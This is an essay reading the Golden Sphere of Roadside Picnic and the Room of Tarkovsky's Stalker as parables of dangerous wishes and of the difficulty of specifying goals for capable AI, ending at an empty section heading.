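# The Golden Sphere of "Roadside Picnic" as a parable of dangerous wishes

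## What is the Golden Sphere, and what does Redrick ask of it?

The Golden Sphere is an alien object in *Roadside Picnic*, a 1972 Soviet science fiction novel by the brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky. Smugglers in the novel say it grants wishes. On the last page one of them, Redrick Schuhart, stands in front of it but cannot say what he wants, so he asks it to work that out for him. Writers on artificial intelligence cite the story because people who build a very capable machine have to tell it what to aim for, and they may also be unable to put that into words. *The Golden Sphere* (2026), an essay about the race between AI companies, likens the machine they hope to build to the Sphere.

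AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want or what is good for them. Researchers use the term for several different aims, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that work towards one can set back another. Value specification is the part of alignment concerned with stating or teaching the goal without leaving out something that matters. People leave most of their conditions unsaid, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) warns that a simple measure of value will miss a great many of them. Redrick runs into two difficulties that *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates, deciding what the target ought to be and finding out what people in fact want.

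### Harmont and its Zone

Some years before the story begins, aliens landed at six places on Earth and left without making contact, perhaps with no more thought for the inhabitants than picnickers give to the insects in a meadow. The characters call this the Visit. Each landing place is now a Zone, full of deadly traps and of objects whose purpose nobody knows. One is at Harmont, a factory town somewhere in the English-speaking world. An international institute studies the Zone, and patrols guard it. Stalkers sneak in illegally, carry out whatever they can and sell it.

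Redrick is twenty-three in the first chapter, a stalker with a day job as a laboratory assistant at the institute. His superior there is Kirill Panov, a scientist who often talks about the wonderful times to come. Redrick later remembers him as a holy man. Kirill dies after a trip into the Zone that was Redrick's idea.

The Zone also affects stalkers' children. Redrick and his wife Guta call their daughter the Monkey because soft golden fur covers her body. At first she is otherwise a cheerful and affectionate girl. As she grows older, the fur coarsens, she stops talking, and she hardly seems to notice her parents, whose money cannot help her.

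Redrick gets the route to the Sphere from Burbridge, an old stalker who has lost both legs to the Zone. Burbridge is nicknamed the Vulture because he came back alone from too many expeditions. He has found the Sphere and drawn a map, but he can no longer walk the route, and he hopes the Zone might give him back his legs. Redrick tells him to go to hell twenty times before taking the map in the middle of a week of drinking.

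### The walk to the quarry

Redrick is thirty-one in the last chapter. The grinder, an invisible trap near the end of Burbridge's route, kills whoever reaches it first and then lets the next person pass. A good stalker can get through everything else on the way, but he needs a second person to get past the grinder. Burbridge has offered one of the youngsters he trains, but Redrick brings Burbridge's son instead. Arthur is a handsome boy not long out of school who tearfully begged to come along. Burbridge does not know that his son has gone, and Redrick has not told Arthur about the trap.

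At dawn Redrick is still telling himself that he has come for the money. He expects to sell the Sphere for half a million and carries a balloon to lift it out of the Zone. When Arthur asks whether the Sphere really grants wishes, Redrick answers "Nonsense!" Then a creak in the fog reminds him of a night at home. The Monkey was screaming at her window, and Redrick's dead father, one of the corpses that have walked home from the cemetery, was answering her from the other side of the house. Redrick began to drink that night. He now sees that the hope of a miracle has kept him going for months, and that he has been ashamed of it.

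Redrick asks Arthur what he would wish for. Arthur says he would ask for legs for his father and for things to be good at home. Redrick calls him a liar, because the stalkers say the Sphere grants only innermost wishes. Arthur blushes and doesn't reveal his real wish.

On the path, Redrick tells himself that he must choose between Arthur and his daughter, the Monkey, and the choice seems obvious to him. Soon afterwards they walk into a patch of scorching air, and Arthur panics and runs the wrong way. Redrick brings him down, lies on top of him until the worst is over, and drags him clear. The rescue bothers him later. He tells himself that he was right to save the boy, who is his mine detector and his key to the grinder. But he also has to admit that in the heat he forgot about the key and the Monkey, and dragged Arthur out as he would have dragged one of his family. He considers that he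 might be a good man, then orders himself to stop thinking about it because virtue is no use in the Zone.

Redrick and Arthur then wade through a valley of stinking green slime, under lightning so low that they have to duck their heads below the surface. Redrick comes out enraged, thinking that somebody must pay him for this, though he does not know who. Resting in the shade of a wrecked truck, he swears that nobody will lead him by the nose again and that from now on he will make decisions "about everything for everyone". Arthur, beside him, wonders aloud how they will ever get back, but Redrick does not listen. Only a few lines after taking up everyone's cause, he excludes Arthur from it, thinking that the boy was still a man before but is now nothing, "a talking key".

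When they set out again, Redrick leaves the backpack with the balloon behind and will not say why. He evidently no longer plans to sell the Sphere.

### The wish

The Golden Sphere lies among heaps of ore at the far side of an old quarry. It is coppery rather than golden, and looks as if it fell out of a giant's pocket. Nothing about it gives Redrick hope, but he wants to go and lean against it and rest. The road down runs past an abandoned excavator, and black stains in the dust mark where others have died.

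Arthur throws off his jacket and dances down the slope. Redrick supposes the boy is going to ask for the small secret things a student wants. It takes him a while to make out what Arthur is shouting: "Happiness for everyone! Free! As much happiness as you want!" Arthur calls everybody to gather round and promises that there is plenty and no one will be forgotten. The shouting stops when something transparent in the shadow of the excavator's bucket seizes him, lifts him and wrings him out like washing. One of his shoes flies off over the quarry. Redrick turns round and sits down with his back to the quarry.

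The way to the Sphere is open, and Redrick has to think of a wish. He starts with the Monkey and his father, but as soon as he names them he turns to revenge, wanting the bastards to pay and suffer as he has. He agrees with every word but can't make a wish of it, because "these are curses, not thoughts". He grows afraid and forbids himself to leave until he has worked out what he needs. He tries to remember something Kirill said and recalls one sentence, that man is born in order to think, which he has never believed. He tries wishing health for us and hell for them, but cannot say who "us" and "them" are.

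Then he thinks about the people he knows. "If I'm happy, Burbridge is unhappy", and if Burbridge is happy, Four-Eyes is unhappy. Four-Eyes is one of the dead stalkers who mark Burbridge's route, now a heap of rags on the rocks. If Raspy, one of the men who end up with the goods from the Zone, is happy, then everyone else is unhappy, and so is Raspy, who is too stupid to notice. By this logic, a wish for any one of them is a wish against another. Redrick stops reasoning and tries to picture how things ought to be, but he sees ugly faces, money, bottles and columns of numbers. He longs to destroy it all, and guesses that only bare earth would be left.

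Jonathan McCalmont, reviewing the novel in Strange Horizons, attributes this failure to Redrick's way of life. A stalker lives on possibilities, so settling for one would end the only self he has. That may be true of stalkers in general, but it fits the scene badly, because Redrick thinks of several wishes and drops each for a reason he can more or less state. He cannot find a good that would not take from somebody else's share, and he blames the people who never let him learn how to think.

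Redrick walks down past the bucket, avoiding the stains and repeating to himself like a prayer that he is an animal and has no words. But he reasons that if the Sphere really is all-powerful and all-knowing, it can look into his soul, and everything it needs must be there because he has never sold that soul to anyone. He tells it, "Figure out yourself what I want—because I know it can't be bad!" Unable to think of anything else, he repeats the dead boy's words about happiness for everyone, and the book ends before any answer comes.

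Redrick makes two requests. He first asks the Sphere to find the wish inside him, without saying what it is, and then states a wish in Arthur's words. Given what he found when he searched himself a few minutes earlier, the first request might not lead to the second. He trusts his soul because it is human and unsold. The chapter's best evidence for that trust is the burning patch, where he saved Arthur without thinking about why he had brought him, but he later killed Arthur, which is the best evidence against it. He told himself he was killing Arthur for the Monkey, yet the wish leaves her out unless "everyone" covers her.

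### Unsatisfied, forgotten, wronged

The words Redrick borrows for his wish differ between the Russian and the English, and between the two English translations. The Moscow publisher AST opens its blurb for *Пикник на обочине* (2021), an annotated edition of the novel, with the Russian wording, which it calls a cult phrase for several generations: «Счастье для всех, даром, и пусть никто не уйдет обиженный!» Literally, this means "Happiness for all, free, and let no one go away *obizhennyi*!"

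Antonina Bouis's 1977 translation, the first into English, gives Redrick's wish as "HAPPINESS FOR EVERYBODY, FREE, AND NO ONE WILL GO AWAY UNSATISFIED!" (quoted in Strange Horizons). Olena Bormashenko, who grew up with the Russian text, told Books & Culture (2012) that she began her own translation because the old one did not do the book justice. Her *Roadside Picnic* (2012) has "HAPPINESS, FREE, FOR EVERYONE, AND LET NO ONE BE FORGOTTEN!"

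*Obizhennyi* comes from a verb that means to wrong, hurt or offend somebody. It describes someone who has been treated unfairly and feels it, including a person who gets the worst share when something is divided. No single English word covers all of these senses, and each translator has kept part of the meaning.

"Unsatisfied" is about wants. A person can go away unsatisfied even if nobody has harmed him, because he hoped for more. So Redrick makes the largest request in Bouis's translation, where he asks that everybody, including Burbridge and Raspy, get enough of what they want. A moment earlier he had reckoned that this was impossible, since what these men want harms other people.

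Bormashenko's "forgotten" concerns whom the wish includes. It keeps the sense of a person whom others pass over, and it fits the Monkey, or a stalker of whom only rags remain. But asking that no one be forgotten is weaker than asking that no one be wronged, because one can remember a man and still wrong him, as Redrick did all morning with Arthur.

In the Russian wording, the wish fails if anyone goes away wronged, however many others are happy. Redrick let a boy die a few steps away so that he could make this wish, and on that reading it has already failed once. His word for "free," *darom*, means for nothing, as a gift, which also conflicts with his oath an hour or so earlier that somebody would pay.

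Russian *pust'* means "let", so Redrick is pleading, but Bouis's "will go away" turns the plea into a promise. In Bormashenko's translation, Arthur announces that no one will be forgotten, while Redrick asks that no one be forgotten. But she leaves out the phrase about going away, and so loses the image of guests leaving a table. Ursula K. Le Guin, in her foreword to Bormashenko's translation, finds an "unmistakably bitter political meaning" in the line, though she refuses to reduce the novel to a fable about Soviet failure.

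### From journal to restored text

The brothers wrote the novel between January and November 1971, and the Leningrad journal *Avrora* printed it in 1972 with only minor damage, mostly to the swearing. The book edition took eight years. Boris Strugatsky's afterword describes eighteen pages of objections from the language editors at the publishing house Young Guard, with 380 items grouped under immoral behaviour, physical violence and vulgar expressions. The items listed under violence included Redrick's curse on the bastards in the last scene and the moment when he hits himself in the face because he can't find the words. In 1977 the brothers conceded some points. To be left in peace, they also added an explanation of the Sphere as a "bionic device" that picks up biological currents.

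The cut version came out in 1980, in an anthology that Boris Strugatsky disliked even holding. Bouis's translation appeared three years earlier, so those cuts cannot explain her wording. Later editions restored the brothers' original text, and World Literature Today notes that Bormashenko translated from it. That text does not include the bionic device, and readers have only the stalkers' word for what the Sphere can do.

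## Does the novel show that the Sphere grants wishes?

Only one living character in *Roadside Picnic* claims to have got anything from the Golden Sphere. Burbridge, the stalker whose map Redrick later follows, brings it up in the second chapter, three years before the walk to the quarry. He is lying by a gap in the cemetery wall at the edge of the Zone. His legs have gone as soft as rubber below the knees, and a patrol car is blocking the road. He is begging Redrick not to leave him there, so he has good reason to exaggerate what he can offer in return.

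Burbridge makes an oddly modest claim for the Sphere. He admits that people tell lots of stories about it and that he has told some himself. He says it can't grant every wish, or he would be living in Europe with plenty of money. He got neither money nor eternal youth, but he does have the only things he asks it for: "I have my health. And I got good kids. And I'm alive."

The modesty makes Burbridge easier to believe. So does what Redrick and Arthur find on his route: rusty tin cans under the wrecked truck, and two alien objects that he seems to have thrown away on the way back because he was too frightened to carry them. He almost certainly reached the quarry and returned, but it is less clear whether the Sphere gave him anything. He boasts of his health even though he has no bones left in his shins, and he seems to credit the Sphere with whatever he still has.

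Burbridge does have an argument, though, based on his own survival. He names one dead stalker after another and asks Redrick why he alone is left. Redrick says it is because he was always scum. Burbridge agrees that a stalker has to be, but says the others were just as bad and died anyway, so there must be some other cause. But a deadly trade can leave one survivor through luck alone. If thirty stalkers each have a one-in-ten chance of reaching old age, the chance that at least one does is about 96 percent, and he will probably have an explanation for why he survived. If some of the dead had also asked the Sphere for a long life, they could not report that it had failed.

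It also isn't obvious that the others were just as bad. Burbridge came back alone so often that the other stalkers finally warned him not to do it again. Unlike the Sphere, Redrick's explanation accounts for this.

Another survivor, Dixon, nicknamed the Gopher, seems to make the same mistake. He is the only stalker who has ever gone through a grinder and lived, and he believes that Burbridge pulled him out. Redrick thinks this is impossible. He believes Dixon got lucky and Burbridge only carried him home afterwards.

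### Beautiful children and innermost wishes

Burbridge's children are better evidence than his survival, because everyone in Harmont expects long contact with the Zone to change stalkers and their offspring, as it does. A specialist has told Guta that her daughter, the Monkey, is no longer human. Burbridge has spent half a lifetime as a stalker, yet his children, Dina and Arthur, are both beautiful and look like neither parent. Redrick thinks of Arthur as a son the Zone granted. Above the quarry, he looks at the black stains in the dust and wonders if each was a person who died for one of Burbridge's wishes: a safe return from a basement, a magnet brought out in one piece, Dina, Arthur.

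Redrick is guessing, and the dates suggest a more ordinary explanation. Not long before the walk, a scientist remarks that people have been digging in the Zone for two decades. Arthur has only just left school, so he was born within a few years of the Visit, when his father can't have had much exposure to the Zone. Dina is a grown woman and may be older than the Zone. Redrick had been going in for years before Guta became pregnant, so his longer exposure before becoming a father could explain the difference between the two families.

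The stalkers' rule about innermost wishes would explain Burbridge's mixed results. Redrick describes innermost wishes as the kind that would have you ready to jump off a bridge if they didn't come true. By this rule, Burbridge got his children because he wanted them that badly, and didn't get the money because he didn't want it as much. But the rule would fit the opposite result equally well. If he had come home rich, with children like the Monkey, stalkers could have said that money was his innermost wish. To test the rule, somebody would have to establish a man's innermost wish before he set out and then see what he got, which nobody in the book does. Redrick has never seen the Sphere when he repeats the rule, and he is using it to tease a boy who has just given him a dutiful answer.

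Burbridge could supply a test now, since he plainly wants his legs back more than anything, but even he says only "maybe".

Redrick's faith in the Sphere grows along the route, but he learns nothing that would justify it. When he tells himself that he must choose between his daughter and Arthur, a sceptical voice in his head adds that this is true only if miracles are possible. The thought horrifies him and he suppresses it. By then he needs the Sphere to work, because otherwise he is leading Arthur to his death for nothing.

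When Redrick sees the Sphere, it looks like junk left over from the Visit, and nobody seems to have placed it there. This counts against the idea that the aliens set out a wishing machine for people to find, but it is little evidence of what the object can do. The most puzzling objects in the Zone can look ordinary. An "empty", for instance, is a pair of copper disks with a gap between them that no force can close or widen.

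Redrick's first look at the Sphere disproves part of the legend. In the stories it often floats and dances in the air, and he can see that it does neither. A little later, as he stumbles across the quarry floor, the rippling hot air makes it seem to dance. An earlier visitor, half dead from the walk, might have seen the same shimmer and started that story in good faith. The longer Redrick looks at the Sphere, the more he wants to lean against it. The Sphere may be acting on him, or he may just be exhausted.

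### What the physicist knows

Valentine Pillman, a Nobel laureate in physics who advises the United Nations on the Zones, is the character best placed to judge the stalkers' stories. One evening he gets drunk in the Borscht, a Harmont bar, with Richard Noonan, a friend of Redrick's who is secretly watching Burbridge. Noonan wants to know what the Visit was about.

Pillman warns Noonan that his question belongs to a pseudoscience called xenology, which assumes that aliens think like people, but he answers it anyway. He asks Noonan to imagine a car pulling off a country road into a meadow. Young people get out, light a fire and play music all night. In the morning they drive away, and the animals creep out to find spilled petrol, old spark plugs, apple cores, a monkey wrench and wilted flowers from another meadow. The Zones would be similar litter, left by travellers who may not have noticed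 that anyone lived here. Pillman calls this more an impression than a hypothesis.

He mentions two rival hypotheses, which he says are more flattering to people. In one, the aliens left samples of their technology on purpose, so that people would study them, make a great leap and signal that they were ready for contact. In the other, the aliens never left and are hiding in the Zones to study people and prepare them for a "time of cruel miracles".

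In a 1975 essay on the novel, included in *Microworlds*, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem objects that Pillman has left out the simplest possibility, an accident. He points out that cities cover less than one percent of the Earth's surface, so picnickers choosing a spot at random were unlikely to land on Harmont. He proposes that an unmanned ship carrying samples broke into six parts and spilled its cargo. This would explain why nobody saw any aliens, why the objects lie about in disorder, and why so many of them, damaged in the crash, are deadly. If the senders had fitted a safety device in case of a breakdown, it would also explain why the Zone's hazards stop at a sharp boundary.

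Lem also argues that nearly all the objects are small enough for one man to carry, as if somebody had meant them for human hands. This is his weakest point, because stalkers bring out what they can carry, so the goods that reach the market will be portable whatever the aliens intended. The Sphere does not fit the pattern, because Redrick needs a balloon to lift it.

None of the four accounts settles what the Sphere does, but each makes the stalkers' belief more or less likely. If the aliens were picnickers, the Sphere might be powerful, but it would be strange if something they dropped understood what a man in Harmont wants for his daughter. Pillman says xenology wrongly assumes that aliens think like humans, and belief in a wish machine makes the same mistake about a machine. If the aliens sent samples, or are still here studying people, they may have built something with human wishes in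 mind. If Lem is right about the crash, whatever they built is probably broken.

Pillman also divides the contents of the Zone into groups. Some objects are useful although nobody understands them, such as batteries that never run down and bracelets that stimulate the body. He compares the people who use them to a laboratory monkey that presses a red button for a banana and a white one for an orange, but doesn't know how to get fruit without buttons. Other objects have no use but contradict current physics, such as black beads that take in light and release it after a pause, at a lower frequency. He puts the "wish machine" in a third group, of things that scientists have never handled and know only from hearsay. He later adds a fourth group for the Zone's effects on people.

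When Pillman calls something hearsay, he means that nobody at the institute has been able to check it, but stalkers' hearsay is sometimes right. His list of legends also includes "happy ghosts", a dangerous kind of turbulence, and Redrick senses one at a safe distance on the last walk. The Sphere turns out to exist too. So the stalkers are fairly good witnesses to what is in the Zone, but much worse witnesses to what the Sphere does, because only someone who had got past the grinder could find out, and only if he could tell a granted wish from good luck.

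The best support for the legend comes from the Zone's effects on people, though Pillman doesn't make the connection. He describes a barber who lived through the Visit and then moves from Harmont to Detroit. Within a year, more than ninety percent of his customers are dead from car crashes, gangsters, falls from windows and other ordinary causes. Fires and floods increase as well. The same thing happens wherever such emigrants settle, in proportion to their number. Pillman thinks this violates causality, and it frightens him much more than the walking corpses do. If the Zone can ruin the luck of strangers in another city, an object that kept one stalker alive for decades would fit in this world. But nobody wished for the customers' deaths, so the case shows only that the Zone can affect chance, not that it can grant wishes.

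Redrick has less evidence to go on than Pillman's monkey, which has pressed its buttons many times and seen fruit come out. He makes only one wish, and the book ends before he can see the result. Even if people all over the world became happy the next morning, he would understand the cause no better than the monkey understands where its oranges come from.

### The explanation of 1977

For a few years, one version of the story contained an official answer. In 1977, to satisfy their publisher, the brothers called the Sphere a "bionic device" that detects biological currents. This description takes the Sphere out of the group of objects Pillman knows only from hearsay. It also explains how the Sphere works, which Pillman cannot do even for the batteries he has had for years.

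The insertion also changes the last scene. When Redrick begs the Sphere to look into his soul, he does not know if anything can hear him. If the Sphere were a detector, he would merely be describing how it works. The rule about innermost wishes would also gain a scientific explanation, since a device that reads the body could ignore what a visitor says. But biological currents would explain only how the Sphere detects a wish, so the reader still would not know whether it grants any or whether Redrick gets an answer.

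The brothers' idea seems to have been closer to Pillman's doubts. In his afterword, Boris Strugatsky prints their first note for the novel, from February 1970. It lists the consequences of the alien visit, including the growth of superstition and prospectors revered as wizards, but doesn't mention an object that grants wishes. Lem says he discussed the Sphere with the brothers, and that they attributed its mixture of fairy tale and horror to chance and the human imagination.

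### Prayer, promise or fairy tale

The three main readings of the ending depend on the Sphere's power to different degrees. Its power matters least if Redrick is praying, because a man can pray sincerely to something that isn't listening. In her foreword, Ursula K. Le Guin reads him as speaking "to God, or to us", and thinks that his salvation is at stake as well as his survival. The scene supports her reading, since Redrick is no longer trying to reason and offers nothing in exchange, though his appeal to an all-powerful Sphere begins with an "if". Le Guin also leaves the outcome open. She asks what these last scenes are testing, if they are a trial, and how anyone would know whether Redrick had passed.

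Le Guin also finds a bitter political meaning in the offer of free happiness for everyone, which readers have connected with Soviet promises of a radiant future. But Boris Strugatsky maintains in his afterword that the novel contained no criticism of the existing order and even seemed to suit the official line against bourgeois society. He wrote this after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when he no longer had a censor to placate. However, he was also trying to show how senseless the eight-year obstruction had been, which gave him a reason to present the book as harmless.

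The text gives the political reading more support than he allows. Kirill, who promises Redrick a changed world, is Russian, and the publisher's editors kept asking the brothers to put the word "Soviet" next to his name. When Redrick searches his memory for something to wish for, he finds that Kirill left him only vague pictures, "very kind, but utterly improbable". That is a sad verdict on the promised future from a man who loved Kirill. But Redrick's anger goes much wider than one system. On the way to the quarry he rages at men in ties and uniforms, at speeches, charity, job offers and bright promises, and he asks when he has ever seen a good order.

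Lem admires most of the book but thinks the ending damages it. For him the power of the Sphere is "of course, a naïve belief", but he objects to how the last chapter is built. A hero crosses deadly ground towards a treasure, passes the remains of those who failed, and makes a human sacrifice to reach it. Lem argues that this "black fairy tale" spoils the mystery the book had kept up so well, because a guarded treasure implies that someone set the guard. The aliens stop being unknowable and become monsters again, though invisible ones. The novel ends before the wish comes true, which softens the fairy-tale pattern but does not remove it.

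He is right about the pattern, and a trap that takes one life and then lets the next person through is suspiciously convenient for a story about sacrifice. But he overstates the case in places. In a footnote he has the Sphere itself killing the earlier visitors, although elsewhere in the essay he says that death lies beside it, not in it. The grinder is not a unique guardian either. Redrick thinks of grinders in the plural and knows that they can be tricky, as a stalker would know any other hazard of the Zone, and one of them happens to lie across this road. The stalkers have made the arrangement into a quest by telling one another that the Sphere is worth a life.

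Istvan Csicsery-Ronay argues that the fairy tale is the point of the ending. His essay "Towards the Last Fairy Tale" (Science Fiction Studies, 1986) traces the form through the brothers' work from 1963 to 1972. Their early space adventures borrow the form from the Soviet production novel and share that genre's confidence. The happy ending grows more remote in the books that follow, until it arrives in two novels of the later 1960s but excludes humanity. *Roadside Picnic* ends at the wish. Csicsery-Ronay sees this "desperate utopian wish-prayer" as the source of human ethical value and thinks the happy ending survives in it as a possibility.

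This reading does not need a working Sphere, and unlike Lem's, it explains why the brothers ended the novel where they did. In a fairy tale, the ring or the lamp has to work. Here Redrick comes to want happiness for people he was cursing a few minutes earlier, and that change has happened whether or not anything in the quarry can hear him. But it is hard to call his wish the source of ethical value without adding that he could not find a wish of his own and used one that belonged to a boy he had brought there to die.

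## What does Tarkovsky's Room grant, and why does nobody go in?

In Andrei Tarkovsky's film *Stalker* (1979), for which the Strugatskys wrote the screenplay, the Golden Sphere is replaced by a Room that supposedly grants a visitor's deepest desire. A guide called the Stalker takes two clients, the Writer and the Professor, through the Zone to reach it. All three arrive alive, but they argue at the door, sit down outside it and go home without making a wish.

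### From Sphere to Room

Tarkovsky wrote in his diary in January 1973 that the novel "could make a tremendous screenplay". Arkady Strugatsky needed several meetings to find out that the director cared only about the last part, the approach to the Sphere. After that the brothers worked by trial and error, because Tarkovsky could see the film he wanted but couldn't describe it to them. Milenic and Lapina-Kratasyuk (2020), in *From Roadside Picnic (the Strugatsky Brothers) to Stalker (Tarkovsky)*, count at least ten versions of the script. Franz (2009), in *Stalker*, an edition of the film's dialogue, gives the brothers' figure of six and adds an assistant's recollection that Tarkovsky then wrote about a dozen more himself. The brothers published an early version as a story, *The Wish Machine*.

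In the early drafts the guide still resembles Redrick. He sacrifices the Professor in the hope of healing his daughter, goes home to his family and realises he has received money instead. The Writer has left the group and gone to his death, and the script ends when the Professor's bomb explodes. In August 1977, Tarkovsky noted that the Strugatskys were rewriting the story around a new Stalker, who should be "a slave, a believer, a pagan of the Zone" and no longer a kind of drug dealer or poacher.

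Such a man could hardly kill a client for a wish. Milenic and Lapina-Kratasyuk show that the irreversible acts disappeared one after another, until the Writer stayed with the party, the Professor did not detonate his bomb and the Stalker did not enter the Room. The old plot seems to survive in the backstory of a stalker nicknamed Porcupine, who never appears on screen.

In 1979 Tarkovsky told the Italian screenwriter Tonino Guerra that the script of *Stalker* had nothing in common with the novel except the words "Stalker" and "Zone" (the interview is reprinted in *Diary of a Screenwriter*). Adam Roberts (2026), in *Tarkovsky’s ‘Stalker’ (1979)*, says this isn't true. He points out that in both works the stalker has been in jail, has a wife who doesn't want him to go back, and has a daughter called Monkey whom his trips into the Zone have harmed. In both, something from outside the Earth made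 the Zone, and at the end of the journey, beyond a stretch called the meat grinder, is something that supposedly grants a person's true wish.

Roberts has the stronger argument, though he agrees that the film differs greatly from the novel in tone and pace. Tarkovsky's list of what the film kept leaves out a major element, the mystical place where wishes come true. Even Arkady Strugatsky, who said much the same as Tarkovsky in 1987, included it alongside the two words.

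The change from an object to a place matters. Franz observes that someone could carry the Sphere out of the Zone, whereas people have to go to the Room as pilgrims go to a shrine. Redrick sets out with a balloon and a price in mind for the Sphere, but nobody can put a price on the Room. For Milenic and Lapina-Kratasyuk, another key difference is that the Sphere fulfils every wish and the Room only the deepest ones. But the stalkers in the novel already say that the Sphere grants only the deepest wishes, and Tarkovsky made this the main danger of the journey.

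### What happened to Porcupine

The audience learns about Porcupine in pieces, from three men who don't agree about him.

The Stalker says that Porcupine was his teacher and led people into the Zone for years until something in him broke. Porcupine trampled a flower garden there, and when the Stalker asked why, he told him he would understand later. The Stalker thinks Porcupine was simply being punished. While the Stalker is out of earshot, the Professor tells the Writer that Porcupine came back from the Zone one day, suddenly became unimaginably rich, and hanged himself a week later.

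The next piece comes after the grinder, which in the film is a long tunnel. The Stalker has the Writer draw a match to settle who goes first, and the Writer gets through unharmed. The Stalker mentions only afterward that Porcupine lost a brother in the tunnel, a sensitive and gifted man, and recites one of the brother's poems. In the poem, which is really by the director's father, Arseny Tarkovsky, the speaker counts up the good things in his life and finds after each that it is not enough. The Writer doesn't want to hear poetry, because he noticed that the Stalker had held out two long matches. The Stalker replies that the matches mean nothing, that he never decides anything, and that somebody has to go first.

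Roberts writes that Porcupine sent his brother through ahead of him. Nobody in the film quite says so, but it is easy to believe after the scene with the matches.

At the door of the Room, the Writer asks why Porcupine hanged himself. The Stalker says that Porcupine had gone into the Zone for gain and destroyed his brother for money. The Writer understands that, but not why Porcupine never went back for his brother's sake, and he asks whether Porcupine had repented. The Stalker starts to say what Porcupine wanted, then breaks off and admits that he doesn't know.

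The Writer answers that Porcupine did beg for his brother, crawling through this very puddle on his knees, but received a fortune because he could not have received anything else. In the Writer's account, the Room responds to a person's nature, which has governed him all his life without his knowing it, while conscience and anguish are products of the brain. He says Porcupine understood this and hanged himself.

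In *Sculpting in Time*, his book on film-making, Tarkovsky accepts this explanation. He writes that Porcupine received his most heartfelt desire instead of the wish he had wanted to believe was most precious to him. Tarkovsky attributes the story to the Stalker, and Roberts also credits the Stalker with the point about true wishes. But in the dialogue that Franz transcribes, the Writer gives the explanation and describes Porcupine begging on his knees. This affects how far to trust the explanation, because the Stalker knew Porcupine for years, while the Writer first heard of him that day. The Writer also needs the begging for his argument, since without it there is no gap between what Porcupine asked for and what he got.

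On the Stalker's account, there may be no gap between what Porcupine asked for and what he wanted. He may have wanted money, received it, and been unable to live with his brother's death. If he did beg for his brother, the Room may be unable to raise the dead and may have given him the next thing he wanted. His failure to return proves little, because he would have had to face the grinder again, perhaps by sending someone else ahead of him, and a guilty man doesn't always try every remedy before he kills himself. Even the link between the Room and the money is uncertain. The Stalker says that wishes do not come true at once, so any windfall in the following weeks would have looked like the Room's doing.

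The suicide raises another problem for the Writer's theory. If Porcupine wanted money most, and his grief was only something his brain had made up, he should have enjoyed being rich, but he killed himself within a week. Perhaps he did want the money more strongly, but also wanted to be a man who didn't. The Writer could then still be right about what the Room grants, but he would be wrong about what a person is, because that second wish had no influence on the Room even though it was strong enough to drive Porcupine to suicide.

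### The bomb and the door

The Professor has come to destroy the Room. Roberts takes his aim to be a Nobel Prize, which the Writer has taunted him with wanting, but the Professor concedes this only sarcastically, to end a quarrel. He reveals his purpose near the Room, when he finds a working telephone and calls his old laboratory to gloat. He and his colleagues once built a twenty-kiloton bomb to destroy the place. The others then decided that even a miracle is part of nature, and so in some sense a hope, and hid the bomb. He has found it and is carrying it in his rucksack.

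The Professor asks his companions to imagine what will happen when everyone believes in the Room. Thousands will come, including failed dictators and self-appointed benefactors of mankind who want to remake the world rather than gain money or inspiration. The Stalker protests that he doesn't bring people like that. The Professor answers that he is not the only stalker, and that no stalker knows what his clients want or what they take away.

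The Writer answers this argument by saying that one person cannot hold enough hatred or love to cover all of humanity. People want money, a woman, or to see the boss run over by a car. He sees a just society or the kingdom of heaven on earth as an ideology, which nobody wants in the way the Room requires. If he is right, a dictator would leave the Room with some private satisfaction, and the world would be safe from him. But then Redrick's happiness for everybody is not a wish either, and the Sphere would have had to ignore his words and grant something smaller.

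The Writer offers no evidence for this view of people, and it would only partly reassure the Professor, because thousands of visitors with private grudges could do plenty of harm even if none of them had a grand wish.

The Professor believes he is protecting mankind, but the man on the other end of the telephone, who knows him well, accuses him of settling a score. The man says the Professor has wanted to hurt him for twenty years, ever since he slept with the Professor's wife, and is delighted to have found a way. He may be wrong, but the accusation raises a doubt about the Professor's motives.

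At the threshold the Stalker tells his clients that this is the most important moment of their lives. He says they needn't speak, but should concentrate and try to recall their whole past, because thinking about it makes people kinder, and that above all they must believe. He invites the Writer to go first. The Writer refuses, saying that reviewing his life is unlikely to make him kinder and that he finds it humiliating to snivel and pray. The Stalker turns to the Professor, who takes out the bomb.

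The Stalker tries to seize the Professor's bomb, and the Writer throws him off. Weeping, the Stalker asks why they want to destroy the only place left for people who have nothing more to hope for. The Writer accuses him of enjoying the power and says stalkers never go into the Room themselves because that power already gives them what they want. The Stalker answers that a stalker must not enter, or he will end like Porcupine. He calls himself a louse who has achieved nothing and could give his wife nothing, but says that here he can help people as wretched as he is, and he asks for nothing more.

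The Writer half believes him, and gives two reasons for staying out. The first follows from his theory about Porcupine. He doesn't want to pour the filth that has built up inside him over anybody's head, even the Stalker's, and then put his own neck in a noose. He would sooner drink himself to death at home. The second reason would apply to anyone. He asks how they know the miracle exists, whether the Stalker has ever brought anyone here who left happy, and who told them about the Zone, Porcupine and the Room. The Professor answers that the Stalker did, says that in that case he no longer sees the point of coming, and takes the bomb apart.

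The Writer has two reasons to stay outside. If the Room works, it will give him something vile, and if it doesn't, he loses nothing by not going in. But this argument depends on his low opinion of himself, and his behaviour counts against that opinion. A minute after calling conscience an invention, he turns down his deepest desire because it might hurt other people.

The Room would be harmless for anyone whose deepest desire is harmless, whether or not that person knew what it was. But a visitor who doesn't know his deepest desire can't tell whether it is harmless, and careful wording won't protect him, because the Room doesn't need words. He could find out by going in, but by then the Room would already be granting the wish. Redrick asks the Sphere to look into his soul because he is sure that nothing bad can be there. The Writer could make the same kind of request of the Room, but he is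 nearly sure of the opposite, and neither man has much evidence. Criterion's *Stalker*, an essay on the film, notes that the deepest desires of the three men are never definitively identified. The Stalker can't help his clients with this, because he never knows in advance what sort of people he is leading. He says that this becomes clear only in the Zone, when it is sometimes too late.

The three men sit in silence. The Stalker remarks how quiet it is, and thinks of bringing his wife and daughter to live here, where nobody would hurt them. Franz points out that *obizhennyi*, the word for the wronged in Redrick's wish, comes from the verb the Stalker uses for "hurt". Redrick asked on behalf of everyone, while the Stalker would settle for keeping two people safe in a place with nobody else in it.

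### Cowardice, prudence or lost faith

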